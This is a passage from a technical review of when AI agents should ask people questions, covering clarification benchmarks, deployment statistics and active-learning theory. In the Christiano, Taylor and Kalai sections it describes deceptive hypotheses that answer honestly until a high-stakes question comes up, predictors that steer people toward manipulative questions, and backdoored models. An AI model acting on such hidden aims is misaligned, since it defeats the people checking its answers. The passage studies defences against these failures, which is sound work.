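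Deng and colleagues tested the model with five different agents handling requests to a shop and an airline. It raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training averaged 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, which were not part of the training, but there were only 50 of them, so each counted for two percentage points of the airline success rate.

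Missing information explained only a few of the failures. One of the five agents succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague requests and 18% when it had the full request from the start. Deng and colleagues also found that raising the limit on questions helped only up to a moderate number, after which success levelled off or fell.

### What delay costs

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of when an agent receives missing information, separately from its own decisions about when to ask. They removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it in a message partway through, while preventing the agent from asking. They set the message's timing as a percentage of the number of actions the agent usually took with full instructions. The study covered 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs.

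The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks come from a benchmark called MCP-Atlas and the code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use: which data to use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
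| Code repair: the goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: which data to use | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: a rule to follow | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

The tool-use tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% mark fell on the first or second action. By the 30% mark, learning the goal had lost most of its value. In code repair, late information was still much better than none, which contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' own abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Even in tool use, late clarification and never asking mostly differed by about one percentage point. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

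Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to shrink as the agent commits itself:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t) \;\le\; \mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. An agent can usually rewrite code, which may be why late information helped more in coding tasks. Delay still wastes work, though. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, a fully informed agent would have avoided none of the actions taken before a message at the 10% mark, but about 22% of those taken before a message at the 90% mark. The 22% figure probably overstates the waste, since some of those actions taught the agent something useful.

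In a further 300 sessions on the office tasks, three models from late 2025 could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every task had something missing. They also conclude that no model asks at the best time, but the evidence for an early deadline comes mostly from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point, and agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

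### Five minutes of questions beforehand

An agent can also ask about the goal before it starts. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this with five minutes of a person's time. In the paper's approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes the questions. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses are valid.

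Some participants wrote a description of their preferences. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had invented. For news, two more groups rated real articles, selected either at random or for variety. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier responses. Methods scored higher if they improved these predictions quickly.

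Open-ended questions worked better than written descriptions for news and email addresses, and about equally well for the moral question. For news, they also beat both ways of rating articles. Li and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a reader who says they like science and dislike finance, but mentions playing tennis and reading about it a lot only when the model asks about hobbies. The agents in Dong and colleagues' experiments could not have asked that question, because they needed a fixed list of answers to calculate a question's value.

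Participants also rated mental effort from 1 to 7, and generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. Open-ended questions were the most informative but took more effort than those two types. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject, and in the moral task the differences between GPT-4's questions and written descriptions were not statistically significant.

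### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted 7.1%. A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next. Across all tasks, new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let Claude run without approving each action.

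Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but the rise may instead occur because complex tasks involve more actions per turn. An agent that stopped to ask at random after 1% of its actions would ask in about 5% of five-action turns and 15% of sixteen-action turns. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

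Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for passwords or other access. Inferring the user's preferences could not have replaced the access requests. Among users' interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and an earlier question might have prevented some of these. Claude classified the reasons itself, so the percentages are approximate.

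Users also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to missing information. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of programming sessions, a user asked an agent to update a README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Neither count includes wrong guesses that the user didn't notice.

A low rate of questions isn't necessarily a problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. If the user checks the result after ten actions and can easily undo them, guessing may well be better than asking.

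To judge whether an agent asks at the right moments, researchers would need to know how often the user's answer changed what the agent did, and how often the user would have objected to something it did without asking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects logs of 20,574 real programming sessions, where researchers could look for such cases. The logs come from developers who made them public, and they can show only the wrong guesses that someone eventually noticed. Measuring the rest would require an experiment in which the agent sometimes withholds a question it would have asked, and the user later judges the result.

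## Can a few questions expose errors that are rare and adversarial?

If a system gets one answer in 100,000 wrong, spot checks will almost never find the error, and it may occur where it does the most harm. Paul Christiano posed this as an open problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, published on Arbital. In his version, a predictor imitates a person's answers, and the problem is to choose the few answers worth checking.

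### One check a day

The predictor answers N = 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer one. A day is good if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable, and bad otherwise. Christiano wants to guarantee as few bad days as possible, even if the predictor's errors fall in the worst possible places. This worst case is a real concern with a powerful predictor, because some of the hypotheses it considers may contain intelligent agents with their own aims. Such a hypothesis could stay credible by matching the person's answers on every ordinary question, but give false answers on the few questions where they have large effects.

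The predictor is otherwise very good. Christiano supposes that another predictor, GoodEnough, always makes acceptable predictions, and he compares the predictor with it by log loss. A prediction that gave probability p to the person's actual answer loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 10 bits at p = 1/1,024. Over any sequence of answers, however long, the predictor loses at most R = 10 bits more than GoodEnough. If its expected loss over a day exceeds GoodEnough's by less than 1 bit, all of that day's predictions are acceptable. The questions come from the same distribution every day.

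R is roughly the number of bits needed to single out the right hypothesis. Suppose a predictor averages over 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, one of which is right. It assigns any sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the right hypothesis assigns it, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits higher than the right hypothesis's.

Now let the person check a random question each day. On a bad day the predictor's expected loss, summed over all N questions, is at least 1 bit above GoodEnough's, so a random question carries an average of at least 1/N bits of it. The total can't exceed R, so on average

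$$\text{bad days} \times \frac{1}{N} \;\le\; R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \text{bad days} \;\le\; N R = 1{,}000{,}000$$

A million days is about 2,700 years. Even if the bound is loose, random checks can take a very long time to find an error. If two equally likely hypotheses differ on a single question, R is only 1, but a random check finds that question with probability 1/100,000, so the error lasts 100,000 days on average. A check chosen to distinguish the two hypotheses would remove it on the first day.

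Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than min(2^R, N) bad days, or about 1,000. The hard case is a set of equally likely hypotheses that each make one prediction no other hypothesis makes. Suppose an operator lets an agent delete any old folder except one, which could be any of 1,024. The majority of hypotheses will be wrong about that folder every day, and checking any other folder rules out only one hypothesis. Finding the exception may take 1,023 days, a little under three years. The formula includes N because, if there are fewer questions than hypotheses, the person could work through all the questions. Christiano would have been happy with a guarantee of 2^R, or with any number that doesn't grow with N.

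Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give this kind of difficulty a measure, the star number. It is the largest number of questions for which the hypothesis class contains a central hypothesis and, for each question, another hypothesis that departs from the central one on that question alone. They prove that if answers are free of noise, the number of labels that any active learner needs in the worst case to reach an error rate of ε is at least of the order of

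$$\min\{\text{star number},\, 1/\varepsilon\}$$

For the folders, the star number is at least 1,023 and 1/ε is 100,000, so the theorem agrees with Christiano's lower bound up to a constant factor. It also explains why the thoroughness dial was so easy, because a class of thresholds has a star number of 2. If the operator may instead approve of any interval of settings, the star number is infinite, because a tiny interval can contain any one setting and miss all the others.

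### What a blended forecast hides

A lower bound of 1,000 bad days applies even to a predictor whose hypotheses can be inspected. Christiano notes that standard methods can achieve this bound with such a predictor, needing at most 1,000 bad days, if at least a thousandth of the weight is on hypotheses as good as GoodEnough. In these methods, the person answers the question each day on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most.

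This is often much faster. For each of eight equally likely hypotheses, A to H, the table gives the probability that the person will say yes to each of five questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Blended forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
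| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| 5 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 50% |

If A is right, question 1 removes E, F, G and H, question 2 then removes C and D, and question 3 removes B, so three answers are enough. Question 4 would have removed only H, and question 5 would have removed nothing.

An opaque predictor, such as a large neural network, gives only the last column, where questions 1 and 5 both have a forecast of 50%. For question 1 this is because half of the hypotheses are wrong, and for question 5 it is because the person is undecided. Question 4 looks nearly settled, although it is the only one of the five that could expose a hypothesis that is wrong only on that question. Information gain would distinguish these cases, but the system needs the individual columns to calculate it.

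One possible way around this is to have the predictor forecast which questions it will answer badly, though Christiano sees no way to make this work in general. If the forecast is right, the person's answer exposes a large error and the predictor learns a lot. If it is wrong, the predictor still learns something about its own failures, though perhaps exponentially more slowly, which is where the 2^R comes from. The difficulty is that the relevant measure is the gap between the predictor's loss and GoodEnough's, and even GoodEnough loses a full bit when a person picks at random between two equally good menus. None of the standard ways of choosing questions that Christiano considered works in the worst case.

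Researchers can search for some rare failures without querying a person. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance that a model produces a particular harmful output when that chance is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling takes too much computation. It splits the rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, and a thousand samples estimate each step fairly well. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to judge which half-written outputs look likely to end in the failure, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards those. So a neural network is not completely opaque to someone who has its weights. But these methods require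 someone to specify the failure first, whereas in Christiano's problem only the person's answer shows that a prediction was bad.

### Questions made of questions

Christiano cares most about a harder version, in which the person answers a question by asking the system smaller questions. Suppose someone wants to know how many 100-bit prime numbers there are. They can't count them, but they can ask how many begin with 10 and how many with 11, and add the two. The system answers "how many begin with 10?" by predicting what the person would say, and the person would in turn ask how many begin with 100 and how many with 101. Every string of up to 100 bits has its own question, so there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions.

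Suppose that for numbers beginning with 100100 the system would predict 10⁴⁰ primes, although only about 2 × 10²⁸ numbers of any kind begin that way. If the system can predict its own bad answer, it includes that answer when it predicts the person's sum for 10010, then 1001, and so on up to the total.

A check near the top may not reveal the mistake. The person would add up the same sub-answers and confirm the predicted total, unless it is absurd enough to notice. To expose the mistake, the person has to answer the question about 100100, which may never come up because the predictor can jump straight to the total.

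Random checks would still allow about 10³¹ bad days here, so a useful guarantee can't depend on N. The same is true of any system that builds answers to hard questions from predicted answers to easier ones, because one bad branch can make the final answer wrong and the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. Christiano thought this version of the problem was much harder to solve, and wrote that if it were impossible, that would be a real challenge to the plan of bootstrapping a capable system in this way.

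### Asking only when the predictors disagree

Searching for contested questions can itself be dangerous. Suppose the system has n predictors, of which one is good and the rest may be arbitrarily bad, and it looks for questions on which they differ to ask a person. A hostile predictor can then determine what the person reads. It only has to disagree about a strange question that would harm the person, such as a manipulative one.

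Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a refinement in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system takes questions as they arrive instead of searching for them. For each question, it compares the predictors that have done well so far. If they roughly agree, it gives their shared answer. If they differ significantly, it asks the person, returns that answer and uses it to score every predictor. A hostile predictor can still answer well until a particular question comes up, but questions that arise naturally are rarely harmful to ask.

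Taylor points out that the predictors may disagree just when stopping to ask is dangerous. As a partial remedy, the system could guess which questions will come up and ask early about those the predictors disagree on. This search has to stay weak, without looking inside the predictors or sifting through huge numbers of possibilities, because a stronger search would again let a hostile predictor choose the question.

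Taylor's scheme is a form of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) presents as a game. For each case in a sequence, the learner either states a probability or abstains. If it states a probability that differs from the true one by more than a set tolerance, it loses the whole game. If it abstains, it sees the person's answer, but it may abstain only a limited number of times.

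With n hypotheses and error-free answers, the learner abstains at most n − 1 times, because it abstains only when hypotheses disagree, and each answer then rules out at least one. If U is a weighted sum of d features, d abstentions are enough, because any further case is a combination of earlier ones and its value can be calculated from theirs. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the benefit with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner that considered both explanations would have abstained when it first saw an American tank in sunshine.

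In Christiano's problem, abstaining prevents bad answers but can require the person to answer many more questions at once. If all 1,024 folders come up on the first day, each is contested, and the person has to answer about a thousand questions that day instead of one. There are then no bad answers on that day or later. This workload is tolerable for a thousand hypotheses but not for the astronomical number that a neural network can represent, and Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple classes. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a similar limit, to a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

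How often a cautious learner abstains also depends on who picks the cases. On the thoroughness dial, the next random setting after n verdicts has about a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling in the undecided gap. Over a million random settings, this adds up to about 28 abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the corresponding formula, 2 log T over T rounds. It also points out that an adversary who always picks a disputed case can make the learner abstain every time.

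Newer work therefore stops counting abstentions on cases that an adversary has inserted. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) describes this model. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that a learner that knows the distribution of the ordinary cases can abstain on an average of only two of them, however many rounds there are. Its number of mistakes is proportional to d log T, where d now measures how rich the hypothesis class is. The learner keeps a score for how much of the class is still possible, and abstains only if more than three quarters of that score would remain whichever answer is correct, so every mistake removes at least a quarter of the score.

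This striking result doesn't solve Christiano's problem. The learner in this model sees the right answer after every round, whereas Christiano's person checks one prediction in 100,000. The guarantee also allows some mistakes, when even one may be unacceptable.

### Later answers to the open problem

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) came closer. Its system imitates a person who can take over at any step, and it keeps an explicit probability for each model of that person. At each step it considers only the most credible models, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three such models give action 1 probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and action 2 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The system then takes action 1 with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.3, and asks the person with the remaining probability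 of 0.5. The chance of asking falls towards zero as the credible models converge.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The system considered 531,441 models of the agent's habits. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, covering about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

The proven bound is far weaker. Writing θ for the probability of asking at each step, w for the prior probability of the correct model, α for the cutoff that decides which models count as credible, and |A| for the number of actions, it is

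$$E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

For the travel agent, if all the models start out equally likely, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem guarantees that questions eventually become rare, but not within any period that matters to a client. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

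Christiano addressed this question in the discussion of the paper's announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the correct answer. Every decision therefore has one hypothesis disagreeing with all the rest. The lone dissenter is right only once, but the system can't tell when, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano guessed that w is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a human.

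Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a scheme that avoids this in most cases. It needs two numbers, a lower bound g on the prior probability of the good hypothesis and an upper bound b on the combined prior probability of all the malign ones. The system adds up the prior weight behind each of two possible answers, leaving out hypotheses that past answers have refuted. It gives an answer if that answer leads by more than b or if no hypothesis opposes it, and otherwise asks. A lead of more than b is safe because the malign hypotheses together couldn't have produced it. When the system has to ask, the weight is split almost evenly, so the reply removes about half of it. Once the remaining weight is down to about b, each reply still removes at least one hypothesis, with a weight of at least g. The number of questions is therefore roughly

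$$\log_2\frac{1}{b} + \frac{b}{g}$$

With b = 0.001 and g = 0.0001, that is about 20. A good hypothesis can start out extremely improbable without causing trouble, as long as the malign ones are not much more probable. In Christiano's example b is close to 1 and g is 1/N, so the formula gives N again.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for a predictor that weighs explicit hypotheses and a person whose answers don't vary at random, but expected the number to be something like the square of b/g if the answers do vary. Nobody knows how large b/g is, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the scheme useless. Opacity also remains a problem, because training a neural network resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and an efficient system probably runs one hypothesis at a time. Running all the serious hypotheses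 side by side could multiply the computation it needs by b/g.

Developers can get visible disagreement more cheaply by comparing a few separately built models, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to do this without a human. Their method takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a random model and accepts it with probability

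$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

The method abstains after m rejections. Suppose one of three models always produces a disguised backdoor, which the two safe models each produce with a probability of one in a billion. The method accepts that output about three times in a billion. For any definition of unsafe, the risk is at most m times the average risk of the s safest models.

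The method abstains more often when the models overlap less. If each candidate has a one in ten chance of acceptance, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, they all fail 99% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Agreement also cannot rule out an error that all the models share. The researchers expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safety training of many models at once.

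### When the right hypothesis is missing

The guarantees for learners that abstain on disagreement assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. Taylor sketched how questioning should go when that is true. An AI has four hypotheses about what its programmer values: that cancer is good, that cancer is bad, that QALYs (years of life adjusted for quality) are good, and that QALYs are bad. It asks whether removing a tumour is good. The programmer says yes, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good". The AI then asks whether killing everyone is good, because that would end cancer. The programmer says no, which leaves only "QALYs are good".

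Without the two hypotheses about QALYs, "cancer is bad" is the only one left after the question about the tumour. The AI then counts killing everyone as good. Because no remaining hypothesis disagrees, it has no reason to ask the operator about this, though the answer would refute the hypothesis. The original list can fail too. An operator who values healthy years but would never force treatment on anyone matches none of the four hypotheses, and two answers leave the AI certain that forced treatment is good whenever it adds QALYs.

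Taylor commented on the sketch that the method works very badly if the hypothesis class lacks the right hypothesis. MIRI added in its talk that this is the normal situation, since the world is too large for any hypothesis that fits inside the system. Cohen and colleagues also concede that assuming the class contains the right hypothesis is infeasible in many realistic settings. They think a close approximation to the person might be good enough, but have not proved this. A version of KWIK allows for some mismatch, but according to Taylor and colleagues, it may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the hypotheses are linear.

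Another approach asks less of the system's beliefs. MIRI's talk considers a system whose prior, Q, differs from an unknown better prior, P, and requires only a "grain of truth":

$$Q(f) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\,P(f) \quad\text{for every } f$$

Here f is any complete set of answers. The system then loses at most log₂ k bits relative to P, so k = 1,024 gives Christiano's R = 10 without any list of hypotheses. MIRI reported early signs that, under this assumption, a system could avoid catastrophic errors in some settings. But a prior that gives no weight to objections to forced treatment fails this condition too.

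A system can test for a missing hypothesis by sometimes asking about cases on which all its hypotheses agree. If the AI had asked the programmer the question about killing everyone, the "no" would have ruled out every hypothesis it had, clearly showing that the list was wrong. The system can't use disagreement to choose these questions. If one in 100,000 of the answers its hypotheses agree on is wrong and it picks questions at random, it will need about 100,000 questions on average to find a wrong one.

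## Can a system avoid irreversible mistakes while asking less and less?

Finding a rare error eventually is enough only if the system can recover from it. If each step is 99.9% safe and a single failure is final, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, each step would have to be about 99.999% safe.

Most learning theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable, so its goal is for average regret per step to fall to zero. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes and has a 37% chance of surviving. In a million steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, which is a tenth of the earlier rate per step, but its chance of surviving is only about 1 in 23,000.

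*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of why learning by trial and error fails here. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. Once it takes action b, it enters a state where it receives nothing forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, nothing it learns afterwards will help.

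Theorists often avoid the problem by resetting the agent after each episode, or by defining regret so that earlier disasters don't count. Under that definition, an agent stuck in a trap is doing as well as anyone could from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. An agent that gets only one attempt needs to learn about traps in some other way, for example by asking the operator.

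### A mentor and a product of probabilities

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that can query an operator, called the mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do with that input. The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret compares the mentor's product with the agent's:

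$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here π^m is the mentor's policy and y_t is the agent's choice. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of getting through safely and the agent a 95% chance, regret is 0.04.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, since a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely doesn't learn how large the risk was. The agent learns only from seeing what the mentor does.

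Plaut and colleagues require both the number of queries per step and the total regret to approach zero as T grows. Total regret can shrink even though risk accumulates with each step, because the agent knows T in advance and can be stricter about acting alone when the task is long. Its total risk over a million steps can therefore be lower than over a thousand. The agent is still judged against the mentor, who may make mistakes or be misled. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is nearly always safe.

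To act without asking, the agent has to transfer what it has seen to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that for any two inputs x and x′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. If L = 0.1 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, copying lowers safety by at most 0.001.

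Whether this assumption holds depends on how the agent describes its situation. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that contains only the width breaks the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. Some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it cannot guarantee this while asking less and less, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

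### Why rare questions can be fatal

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose query rate falls to zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. Every such algorithm therefore has settings where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs beforehand.

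The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and which one is safe varies between sections. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalisation allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer about one section, and it has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

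The proof uses an intermediate number of sections, because the agent could ask about all of them if there were few, and wrong guesses would hardly matter if there were as many sections as steps. In the second case, with L = 1, an agent that always guessed wrong would still have about a 78% chance of survival. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections contain no query. About half of the agent's guesses in those sections are wrong, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. These risks add up to about 11.25, so the agent survives with a probability of about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000.

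### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

This construction works because the safe action can follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is known to the agent and simple in one of two senses.

The first is a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer each time. For a class of 1,024 policies it is at most 10, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with every mistake. For the thresholds on the thoroughness dial it is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a setting in the undecided gap.

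The second condition is a finite VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold approves a low setting and refuses a higher one. This condition is easier to meet, but it requires "smoothed" inputs, meaning that the adversary picks a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself. No region may receive more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 1% of the space gets at most 10% of the probability, which stops the adversary from aiming at an ever smaller gap.

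The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It queries the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. The second part checks the chosen policy's action before the agent takes it. If the policy proposes braking, the agent finds the most similar past query in which the mentor braked. If that query is further from the current situation than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it brakes.

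Hedge limits how often the agent proposes the wrong action, and the check limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. If braking is wrong here, but the mentor braked in a situation at distance δ, local generalisation caps the extra risk at Lδ. The total risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L times the threshold. With a suitable threshold for each T, this product approaches zero:

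$$E[R_T] = O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right), \qquad E[\text{queries}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\Big)\right)$$

Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, n is the number of features that describe an input, and D is the largest distance between any two inputs. σ does not appear under the Littlestone condition.

The upper bounds fall very slowly as the number of steps grows. With one feature and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret is 0.01 and the bound on questions is 100,000, or one every ten steps. With ten features and the same number of steps, the bound on regret is 0.52 and the agent may ask in up to 72% of steps. Lowering that bound to one question every ten steps would take 10⁴² steps. An agent that keeps meeting similar situations would presumably ask less often than these bounds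 allow.

### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent gets no credit for achieving anything, and regret compares its choices with the mentor's on the same inputs, even inputs the mentor would never have faced. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nothing ever resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their regret compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state but may then reach different ones. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step therefore has a regret of almost T if the mentor would have earned the full reward of 1 at each step.

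The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into, or staying out of, any set of states. The guarantee then implies that the agent is about as likely as the mentor to be in that set. If this is true of every set, the agent's reward must be close to the mentor's. When total regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, regret in terms of reward is at most (T + 1)R, which grows more slowly than T because R approaches zero.

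Both this regret and the number of queries grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

again ignoring logarithms and other factors. With one feature, that is about 32,000 queries in a million steps, or 3%. With ten, it is 53%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large, because the agent's questions have to cover an n-dimensional space. They suggest giving the agent a record of the mentor's past behaviour to start from.

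They also acknowledge that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show that a trained agent can fall far short of this. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which agents trained on levels with the coin at the end tend to learn to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask only asked after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. Distances computed from such a state would make a level with a moved coin look familiar, so the agent would have no reason to ask.

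### A prior in place of a distance

An agent can also generalise from a list of hypotheses, as the learners in the last section did. Kosoy's agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes both the environment and how an advisor would act in it, and one is correct. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability, such as 5%.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it has not discarded. If the advisor might take the action under every one of them, the action must be safe, since the advisor takes only safe actions. If even one hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates that step to the advisor. It updates its beliefs based on what it sees and discards any hypothesis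 whose probability falls below a threshold.

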